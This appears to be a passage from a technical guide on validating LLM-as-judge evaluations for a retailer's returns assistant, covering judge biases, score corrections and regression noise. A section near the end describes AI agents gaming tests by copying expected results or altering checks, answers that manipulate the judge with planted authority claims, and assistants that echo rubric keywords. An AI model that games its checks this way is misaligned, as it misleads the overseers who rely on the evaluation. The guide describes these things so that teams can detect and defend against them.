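The position a judge favours changes between experiments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), its choice between two summaries depended on their order in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Prompt layout may be part of the reason. Zarei and colleagues found that in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary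 when the article came first and the second when it came last. They suspect that judges rely on position when they detect little difference in quality.

These results make published figures a poor guide to any particular judge. The retailer should run its real prompt on about 50 pairs of baseline and candidate answers, in both orders, and count how often the judge picks the same position both times. If it picks the first position both times on 15 pairs and the second on three, it clearly favors the first. Nine pairs each way would look more like random variation.

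The usual fix for position bias is to count a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This stops the judge's preferred position from deciding the winner, but it discards information by turning every reversed verdict into a tie. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that four judges from older open model families reversed 55% of their verdicts when the order was swapped. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting the judge answer "equal" and having it consider each criterion before deciding. This made the judges more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Grading each answer separately avoids position bias.

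### Length, formatting and tone

A judge's bias toward long answers would mislead the retailer, whose prompt edit makes answers shorter. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias with 23 answers that contained lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list, then put the new version before the original, so every point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

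Some newer judges still favor padded answers. Soumik tested judges on pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the longer one at least 88% of the time.

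Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The studies' methods probably explain the difference. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, which can hide the effect of length alone. Soumik's padded pairs isolate that effect, so they are better evidence about how a judge treats needless words.

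Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of the judges Soumik tested. On the same scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 for preferring answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68 and GPT-4o only +0.10. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Commey also lists a confident tone among the features that judges reward even when the content is wrong.

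*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for testing length bias. A model uses it to lengthen an answer with relevant but redundant sentences, without adding information or changing the style. The retailer could pad 30 correct and 30 incorrect answers this way and see whether any verdicts change. It can also check for changed verdicts after removing the formatting, and after rewriting wrong answers to sound more certain.

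If the change being tested doesn't involve formatting, code can strip formatting from the answers before the judge sees them. Controlling length also helps. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After a program made the summarisers revise their work to fit a word limit, the longer summary won 57%. Part of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary can contain more facts.

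*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes another repair, a length-controlled win rate. The method fits a statistical model of the judge's preferences and removes the part that length predicts, which brought one benchmark's rankings closer to people's. The retailer can't rely on either method, because its edit is meant to shorten answers. It needs criteria that list what an answer must contain, so that a short answer with all the necessary facts can pass.

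Soumik's most successful general fix combined judging the answers in both orders, a five-part rubric and step-by-step reasoning. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash reached 71%, the highest agreement of any set-up tested, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

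### Outputs from the judge's own model or family

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, but they didn't have enough data to conclude that this was bias.

Awuni and colleagues separated family bias from answer quality by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from the Gemma family gave Gemma's answers 54.3% support, while judges from the other three families gave the same answers 45.9% on average, so Gemma gained 8.4 points from same-family judges. Across the four families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge graded its own answers. A simpler method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, had made Qwen look highly biased and Yi look fair, but it mostly measured which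 family wrote better answers.

Familiarity is a plausible reason that judges favor text from their own model family. Based on the probabilities the judges assigned to its words, text from their own family was about twice as predictable to them as other text. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. The result is a correlation from 2024 models, but it fits the evidence that judges respond to style. Familiarity would also explain why hiding the models' names removed very little of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did.

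Strict pass-or-fail criteria reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used programming tests for which code could determine the correct verdicts. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, yet it wrongly passed its own failures at 20 times the rate at which it passed unrelated models' failures. This is another case in which errors on rare bad outputs barely affected overall accuracy. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100, while two Claude models gave themselves no such advantage.

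Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that got a question wrong may be unsure about any answer to it, and may pick its own by chance. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's preference changed. About half of the earlier results they reproduced lost statistical significance. Pombal and colleagues instead compared outputs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's bias remained in three of four groups. Self-preference therefore seems to be real but smaller than simple win rates suggest, and it varies a lot between judges and tasks.

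In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality and found that, among 20 models, the more capable ones often didn't favor their own answers any less. Having the judge compare separate qualities, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced this bias by 31.5% on average. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges from different model families also reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

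The retailer's prompt edit keeps the same underlying model, so self-preference should affect both versions about equally. The risk is greater when the candidate version uses a new model from the judge's family. In that case, the team can run Roytburg and colleagues' control on its own data. It would collect questions that both the new model and an unrelated model answered wrongly, then check whether the judge passes more of the new model's wrong answers than of the unrelated model's. If so, a judge from a third family should grade the comparison.

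### Preference leakage

A judge can also be indirectly connected to the model it judges, as when a company trains a small, cheap model on answers from GPT-4o and then uses GPT-4o to judge it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two small models on each set of answers. The large models then judged the resulting "student" models against one another.

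Their score compares a student's win rate under its teacher with its average win rate under the two teachers being compared:

leakage = (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate.

If a student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, the average is 50% and the leakage is 20%. Li and colleagues averaged the leakage over the two students in each pair. With Mistral 7B as the student, it was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The GPT-4o and Gemini figure fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% when the judge was more distantly related to the teacher.

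The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small program trained to identify which student had written an answer was right 82% of the time. This suggests that the students had picked up their teachers' style. In a later version of the experiment, rewriting the answers to remove that style cut leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Putting examples from the large model in the student's prompt, without training the student on them, produced no leakage.

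These models are old, and the scores shouldn't be applied to current ones, but a team can still easily create the same arrangement by accident. It should record which model wrote its training data and choose a judge from another family. To test for leakage, it can have a second, unrelated judge grade the same answers and check whether the trained model loses much of its lead. Li and colleagues also reduced the imbalance between errors for and against related models from 17.8 points to 7.3 by adjusting a judge's preferences using a held-out set of examples. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help.

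### Wording of the criterion

A judge can give different verdicts when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. The strictness instruction described earlier, which helped one model and hurt another, is one example. Soumik cites JudgeSense, a benchmark that gives judges equivalent prompts. In its pairwise tasks, eight of nine judges tended to choose the first answer regardless of content. Verdicts from such a judge could look stable across wordings because they depend on the order of the answers rather than what the answers say.

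Judges are also sensitive to the direction of the question. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on negative criteria, which describe a fault, than on positive ones. The retailer can test both kinds of sensitivity by wording its deadline criterion three ways, including one that asks whether any deadline is wrong, and running all three on the same human-labelled answers. The three sets of verdicts should match once those from the negative version are reversed.

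If differently worded judge prompts give different verdicts, the cases where they differ usually show what the criterion leaves open, such as whether "about a month" matches "30 days". The team should define that point and keep the wording whose verdicts best match the labels. It should then check that wording on other labelled answers, since the best of several prompts may have scored well by chance.

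### Repeated runs

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges several times at temperature zero, with caching turned off. Average test-retest reliability, where 1 means perfect repetition, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on a harder benchmark. They also cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of verdicts at temperature zero but as few as 70% at temperature one. Some models now don't accept a custom temperature, so setting it to zero isn't always possible.

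Grading 50 saved answers five times is enough to reveal a very unstable judge. Because the answers don't change, any difference in grades between runs must come from the judge. The team should include borderline answers, since a judge may grade easy ones the same way every time.

A majority vote helps only when the judge is usually right. If a judge gives the correct verdict on an answer 90% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is correct 97% of the time. If it is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 35% of the time. Getting the same verdict repeatedly is therefore no evidence that it is correct. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 but also the strongest position bias of all 21 judges.

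### Answers the judge couldn't have written

A judge can misgrade answers to questions that it can solve itself. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with answers from two chatbots, in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it, although it could solve such problems when asked separately. Asking it to solve each problem before grading reduced the errors to six, but it sometimes still copied a mistake from the answers. The errors fell to three when the researchers had it solve each problem in a separate call and then gave it that solution as a reference.

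*JudgeBench* (2024) made this weakness easier to measure by using pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. A GPT-4o judge chose correctly 56.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Norman and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and a different prompt:

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
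| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

The two best judges had largely overcome the problem by spring 2026, at least on these questions. GPT-5.4 might have done better if the researchers hadn't turned off its extended reasoning. A team could have learned almost nothing about this from the first column. Llama 3.3 70B looked as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at matching people's preferences, but it was wrong about a third of the time when one answer was objectively correct.

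The retailer can have its judge model answer each test question from the same policy text, without seeing the assistant's reply. It can then check whether the judge misgrades replies more often on questions the judge itself answered wrong. If the judge does so much more often, those questions need a reference answer written by the returns specialist, or a person to grade the replies.

### Other languages and specialist fields

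*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. It also suggests that judges may favour familiar text over correct text, which would resemble the explanation for family preference. A retailer that compared its English and Icelandic pass rates might therefore blame its assistant for a gap caused by the judge.

To test whether a judge's verdicts hold in another language, the team can translate 50 labelled answers and have a bilingual reviewer confirm that each translation is still right or wrong in the same way. The judge should give each translation the same verdict as the original. If it doesn't, the team needs human labels in that language and perhaps a different judge model. The team should also test answers to questions that customers wrote in that language, because translations may be unusually tidy.

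Specialist subjects pose a similar difficulty. Zarei and colleagues cite work in which judges agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks requiring expert knowledge. How bad that is depends on how often the experts agreed with one another. For the returns assistant, most of the expert knowledge is in the policy, so giving the judge the right section removes much of the problem. Evaluating a medical or legal assistant may require experts to write criteria for individual cases and keep checking the judge's verdicts.

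### New versions of the judge

Pinning the judge's version delays changes but doesn't prevent them, and a newer version isn't automatically a safe replacement. In Norman and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI models, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 67% with GPT-4o to 81% with GPT-5.4, but position bias nearly doubled. They didn't repeat their tests later to see whether the results held.

A comparison between a baseline and a candidate is valid only if the same judge grades both. Suppose the old judge passed 156 of the baseline's 200 answers and the new judge passes 164 of the candidate's 200. The candidate appears to be four percentage points better. But if the new judge regrades the baseline's saved answers and passes 168, the candidate is two points behind.

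To catch silent changes, the team can have the judge grade the same set of about 100 human-labelled answers every week. The team should first measure how many verdicts normally change between runs. If three usually change and one week 15 do, the judge has probably changed, and the team should check whether it now misses more bad answers before using any new scores.

### Outputs that mislead the judge and agents that cheat

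The assistant's answer is part of the judge's prompt, so text in the answer can influence the verdict without improving the answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tests this by telling the judge that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. The retailer could add a sentence such as "Our policy team has confirmed this" to 30 wrong answers and check that all of them still fail. Checking quotations against the stored policy, as the deadline judge does, reduces the influence of such claims. Telling the judge to treat the answer only as material to grade is also sensible, but the team should repeat the test to see whether it worked.

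Commey warns that a system that can see the judge's rubric may repeat its keywords instead of giving a better answer. A developer could cause this without meaning to deceive the judge, by copying the judge's criteria into the assistant's prompt. The assistant might then say it has "checked every condition" when it has left one out.

Agents have more ways to pass a test without doing the work, because they can act on files and databases as well as write text. An agent might find the expected result and copy it, or alter the check. A team that changes models can't assume the new one will behave like the old one.

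The retailer should keep expected results and grading code where the agent can't read or change them. A person should also read some of the traces that passed, starting with those that finished unusually quickly. If a new model's pass rate jumps, the team needs to know whether the model is issuing more correct refunds or has found a way around the test.

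## Measuring a judge against human labels and correcting its scores

The retailer's judge passed 78% of the baseline's answers and 76% of the candidate's. If the team knows how often the judge fails good answers and passes bad ones, it can estimate the true share of acceptable answers. The method comes from medical screening, where researchers use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. It works for a single version of an application if the team has enough labels. But a release check compares two versions, and the correction can make the result of that comparison worse.

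### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Suppose the returns team has 200 human-labelled answers from the baseline, 100 good and 100 bad, and runs the judge on them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 90 | 10 |
| Bad answers | 30 | 70 |

The first row gives the judge's sensitivity, written *q*₁, as 0.9, and the second gives its specificity, *q*₀, as 0.7. Youden's J combines them:

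*J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1.

This judge has a J of 0.6, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

Plain agreement hides missed failures when bad answers are rare, and it can also favour the wrong judge. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 outputs that included 83 violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B agreed with the labels more often (90% against 85%) but had a lower J (0.49 against 0.61). They prefer judge A because J is the fraction of a true difference that appears in the judged scores. If two versions truly differ by 5 points, their scores from a judge with a J of 0.6 will differ by 3 points on average.

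But judge A's extra false alarms also make its scores noisier, so on these figures the two judges would detect a small difference between versions about equally often with the same number of test cases. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Picking the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which ranks judges exactly as J does, found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain agreement. Half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing, so the gap may be smaller among judges a team would consider.

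A team should still report sensitivity and specificity separately, because J weights both kinds of mistake equally. Passing an answer that tells a customer to post a swollen battery is much worse than failing a correct answer about headphones.

### Which labels to use

The team should tune the judge on one set of labels and measure it on another, just as the team holds back test cases from the assistant's developers. If the judge returns a probability, any answers used to choose a cut-off belong in the tuning set.

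Suppose a developer tries ten judge prompts on the same 50 bad answers, and all ten have a true specificity of 0.7. If their errors are independent, the best of them will appear to have a specificity of about 0.8. Correcting the baseline's score with that figure would give a pass rate of 83% instead of 80%. The effect is smaller in practice because real prompts share many errors. Measuring the chosen prompt on a fresh set of labels avoids the problem.

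Careful labels can also measure the wrong thing. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated how satisfying 150 simulated customer-service conversations were. Two judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at more than 0.8, which most teams would count as a successful validation. But the satisfaction ratings contained essentially no information about whether the assistant had completed the customer's task, since it had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample.

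Another judge in the study read the tool calls and checked whether the assistant had resolved the task. In a larger set of conversations, the assistant had failed in 40.2% overall, but in only 20% of the ones this judge accepted. The returns specialist should therefore label whether an answer follows the policy, not whether she likes it.

### Correcting a single pass rate

Suppose 160 of the baseline's 200 answers are good and 40 are bad. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the judge passes 144 of the good ones. With a specificity of 0.7, it also passes 12 of the bad ones. The total is 156, which matches the number the retailer's judge passed.

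In general, if θ is the true share of good answers, the expected raw pass rate is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

The first term counts the good answers that the judge passes and the second counts the bad answers that it passes. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for screening tests. It changes the baseline's 78% to (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 80%. The candidate's 76% becomes 76.7% if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions.

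These corrections are small only because the scores are close to 75%. With these error rates, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel when 75% of answers are good. The raw score is too high when fewer answers are good and too low when more are.

The corrected rate is much less certain than the raw one looks. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²,

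where *n* is the number of test cases and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set (the human-labelled answers used to measure the judge). The three terms come from the limited number of test cases, the uncertainty in the specificity and the uncertainty in the sensitivity. Dividing by *J*² magnifies all of them. For the baseline, with 200 test cases and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval is about ±13 points. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would have been ±6.

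Lee and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by choosing how many good and bad answers to label. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best split is roughly

*m*₀ = (1/*p* − 1) × √κ × *m*₁, with κ = (1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁).

The team first labels about ten good answers and ten bad ones to get rough error rates, then uses the formula to divide the remaining labels between the two groups. For the retailer, κ is 3, so it should label about 66 bad answers and 134 good ones. Specificity needs fewer labels, even though the judge is less accurate on bad answers, because only a fifth of the baseline's answers are bad. But the new split narrows the interval only from ±12.7 to ±12.3 points. Running 1,000 test cases instead of 200 would narrow it more, to about ±9 points.

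To label enough bad answers, the specialist also has to read many good ones. If a fifth of answers are bad, she has to read about 500 random answers to find 100 bad ones. She can't save time by reading only the answers the judge failed, because the judge would then appear to catch every bad answer.

The team could also leave the judge out. If the specialist labelled 200 random baseline answers and counted the good ones, the interval would be about ±5.5 points, less than half as wide as the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge with unlimited test cases must be to do better than direct labelling with the same number of labels. For an application that is right 80% of the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.89 on both. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and none was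 accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is attractive mainly because a team can reuse it. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the share of good answers changes, provided the judge's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same. A team might therefore measure those error rates once on the baseline and use them to correct the scores of every later candidate.

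### Comparing two versions

The retailer's edit shortens the answers, and the judge may miss omitted conditions more often in a short, confident reply. If its specificity on the candidate's answers is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the raw 76% corresponds to a true rate of (0.76 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or 72%. The candidate would then be 8 points worse than the baseline, although the raw scores differ by only 2. If the specificity is 0.8, the candidate's true rate is 80%, the same as the baseline's.

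There may be too few labels to distinguish these cases. With 100 labelled bad answers from each version, the 95% interval for the difference in specificity is about ±13 points, which is wider than the 10-point change that turns a small drop into a large one.

Applying the baseline's correction to both versions doesn't help the team decide which is better. The specificities cancel, which leaves

difference in θ = (candidate's raw rate − baseline's raw rate) / *J*.

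For the retailer, this turns a drop of 2 points into a drop of 3.3. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can never change which version is ahead. It just enlarges the gap, including any part of it that comes from the judge. Fiedler derives the resulting error in the candidate's corrected rate, where Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are the candidate's error-rate figures minus the baseline's:

error = [θΔ*q*₁ − (1 − θ)Δ*q*₀] / *J*.

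If specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and the candidate's true rate is 72%, the shared correction gives 76.7%, which is too high by 0.28 × 0.1 / 0.6, or 4.7 points.

The shared correction is still closer to the truth than the raw scores in that example because the true drop is large, but it is further off when the versions are nearly equal. If both versions were truly 80% right and only the judge's specificity fell, the candidate's raw score would be 80%, an apparent gain of 2 points. The correction would increase that apparent gain to 3.3 points.

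### When the shared correction gets the winner wrong

Fiedler tested this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark, so that code could determine the true results. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. Fiedler compared two models, treating Qwen 2.5 7B as the current model, with existing labels, and Gemma 3 12B as a challenger with none.

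On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

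The raw scores favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. All four intervals in the first two rows exclude zero, so a team that relied on them would have confidently picked the wrong model. Correcting each model separately removed this false confidence but left intervals too wide to use.

Mistral Large's sensitivity differed between the two models. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which accounts for most of the gap in J mentioned earlier (0.38 on Qwen, 0.09 on Gemma). The interval for Gemma's J included zero, so the judge may have been no better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Correcting Gemma's score with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers gave an estimated accuracy of 24.4%, when the actual accuracy was 76.6%.

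Checking the judge's J on each model would have alerted the team to the problem in biology, but not in maths. The two models' true maths scores differed by only 0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. An interval for J that includes zero doesn't show that the judge's error rates are equal on both models, and a small difference in those rates is enough to distort a close comparison.

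The difference between two models' raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. Both scores were too high by about 39 points, so the difference between them was almost exactly right. On engineering questions, the same judge inflated a true lead of 1.2 points to 9.3, and the shared correction increased it further to 20.8.

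These are old, small models answering exam questions, and the judges had no answer key. The retailer's judge has an easier task because it is given the policy. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a newer study of coding agents, found the same problem between successive versions of an application. It used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software faults and automated tests check the repairs. Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions and had three judges grade their repairs to 250 faults without seeing the test results.

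The judges accepted failed repairs to the same faults more often when they came from a stronger agent. The difference between the top and bottom halves of the agents was 21 to 26 points, depending on the judge. One plausible reason is that better models write more convincing wrong answers. In one pair, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while GPT-5 mini's scores showed a gain of 8.0 and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6.

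Across the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judged difference was off by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised that error to 19.5 points. In eight cases, the judge's interval showed an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, although the new version did score higher on the tests in six of them. No judge confidently called a better version worse. These judges led to overconfidence more often than to choosing the wrong version.

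Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared 25 customer-service agents. Their judge ranked the whole group in nearly the same order as the automatic success checks, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for agents further apart. The success rates were uncertain by nearly 10 points, so some of these apparent errors may come from the success rates rather than the judge. A release check usually compares close versions, so the 31% error rate is more relevant to the retailer than the overall correlation.

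The team regrades the same 100 labelled answers every week to catch changes in the judge. That check won't reveal this problem, because those answers never change and so can't show how the judge handles the candidate's answers.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long answers. The retailer could measure the judge's error rates on the baseline's shortest answers and use those rates for the candidate. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate version that adjusts for several features of the responses. Both approaches depend on identifying the features that affect the judge, and the candidate's answers may differ from the baseline's in ways nobody thought to measure.

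### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with human labels and uses the judge to improve them. The team has people label a random sample of one version's answers, and the judge grades all of them. The estimate is

θ = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers).

The term in brackets corrects for chance differences between the labelled sample and the unlabelled answers. If the judge passes a smaller share of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones, the sample was probably a little too easy, so the term lowers the estimate. The number λ sets the judge's weight. It is 1 in the original method, and at 0 the judge has no effect. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight.

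Suppose the specialist labels 50 of the candidate's 200 answers and passes 37, or 74%. The judge passes 39 of the same 50 (78%) and 113 of the other 150 (75.3%). With a J of about 0.5, the best λ is about 0.4, and the estimate is 74 − 0.4 × (78 − 75.3), or 72.9%. Using the judge's scores lowers the estimate by about a point and narrows the 95% interval slightly, from about ±12 points to ±11.

The labels must come from the version the team wants to measure, because the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers are comparable. If the retailer used the baseline's labels to estimate the candidate's pass rate, λ would have to be 1/*J* for the estimate to be correct on average. Fiedler shows that the formula then becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction, with all its problems.

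With fresh labels, PPI++ is the more precise method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no verdicts. The original prediction-powered method comes next and Rogan-Gladen last, unless the judge is perfect. In simulations where the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

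Chen and colleagues then used human votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as human labels. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. But these judges were poor, and the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given narrower intervals, about 23 to 26 points wide. The experiment shows that PPI++ is the safer correction, but it doesn't show that using a judge was worthwhile there.

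Fiedler's biology results show a similar limit. PPI++ used as many labels as the shared correction but split them between the two models. It put Gemma 14.9 points ahead with one judge and 13.7 with the other. Gemma's true lead was only 4.8 points, which the first judge's interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, and the randomly chosen questions that had labels probably happened to favour Gemma.

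The judge saves fewer labels when comparing two versions than when measuring one. Two versions usually succeed and fail on mostly the same cases, so there is little true difference for the judge to detect, but it can still make mistakes on both answers. Li measured this on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks that experts had graded. With the judges, each label provided as much information as about 1.64 labels without them when estimating one agent's success rate, but 1.30 when comparing two agents. On the coding tasks, with 80 labelled for both versions, adding the judge narrowed the interval by only about 5%.

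Rogan-Gladen's one advantage over prediction-powered inference is that it stays unbiased when the labelled answers contain a different share of good ones from the answers being measured, as long as the judge's error rates are stable. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased in this case. Rogan-Gladen could therefore suit a team that tracks one unchanged version over several months, but stable error rates are a poor assumption for a new candidate.

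### When to correct, relabel or weaken the claim

The team should choose its correction method before looking at the scores. Otherwise it can try several and keep the one that makes the release look best.

The team should then check the judge's sensitivity and specificity on labels held out from tuning. If the interval for J comes close to zero on either version, no formula can correct the scores. The team can instead give the judge better evidence, rewrite the criterion or have people grade the answers.

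Correcting the judge's score is useful when a team wants the pass rate of one version, for example to report how well the assistant is doing this month. PPI++ with a random, human-labeled sample of that version's answers is the best default. Rogan-Gladen with older labels is reasonable only if the application hasn't changed and the judge's error rates are low and well measured.

**Relabeling** is needed when the candidate differs from the current version in anything that might affect the judge, such as its model, length, format or tone. The retailer's edit clearly qualifies. In her two hours, the specialist can label both versions' answers to the same 40 random questions, without knowing which version wrote each answer. The sample will contain only about ten bad answers from each version, far too few to compare the judge's specificity on the two. But her labels directly measure the difference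 in how often the versions answer badly, so the comparison doesn't depend on the judge treating them alike.

**Weakening the claim** is appropriate when the remaining uncertainty is larger than the difference the team cares about. If the two versions get different human verdicts on one question in five, the team can use 40 questions to measure the difference to within about 14 points. The retailer can then say that it found no sign of a collapse in quality, but not that the candidate is 2 points worse or that a drop of 8 points is unlikely. Fiedler recommends reporting whether the scores are raw or corrected, which version the labels came from, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each version, with intervals.

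## Telling a regression from noise

The retailer's judge passed 156 of the baseline's 200 answers and 152 of the candidate's. Twelve cases went from pass to fail, and eight went from fail to pass. If we assume for now that the judge's systematic errors affect both versions equally, chance alone could still produce this two-percentage-point drop, and 200 cases are far too few to rule that out.

### Three sources of variation

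The score could have come out differently even if nobody had edited the prompt. The team might have chosen 200 other customer questions, some of them harder. The assistant might have worded its answers differently on another run, and the judge might have graded the same answers differently. The variances from these sources add up:

total variance = variance from the choice of cases + variance from the assistant's outputs + variance from the judge's verdicts.

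*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a two-part version of this sum for tests with definite right answers, which have no judge to add a third part.

Rerunning the pipeline shows only some of the variation in scores. Regrading saved answers shows how much the judge varies, and generating new answers adds the variation from the assistant. But every rerun uses the same cases, so the team has to calculate the variation from case choice separately. If three runs give 78%, 77% and 78%, the true pass rate could still be several points away. The team can ignore case choice only if it cares about those exact questions, as it might with a list of safety cases.

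An agent's tools and databases can vary as well. Huo and colleagues note that when an agent fails a test, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a defect, an unlucky output or a problem in the environment.

A simple check is to run the baseline twice and treat the second run as the candidate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, comparing two samples from the same model. If the retailer tries this and 14 of the 200 verdicts change, seven in each direction, the 20 changes between the baseline and the candidate are much less alarming, because a rerun alone would account for most of them.

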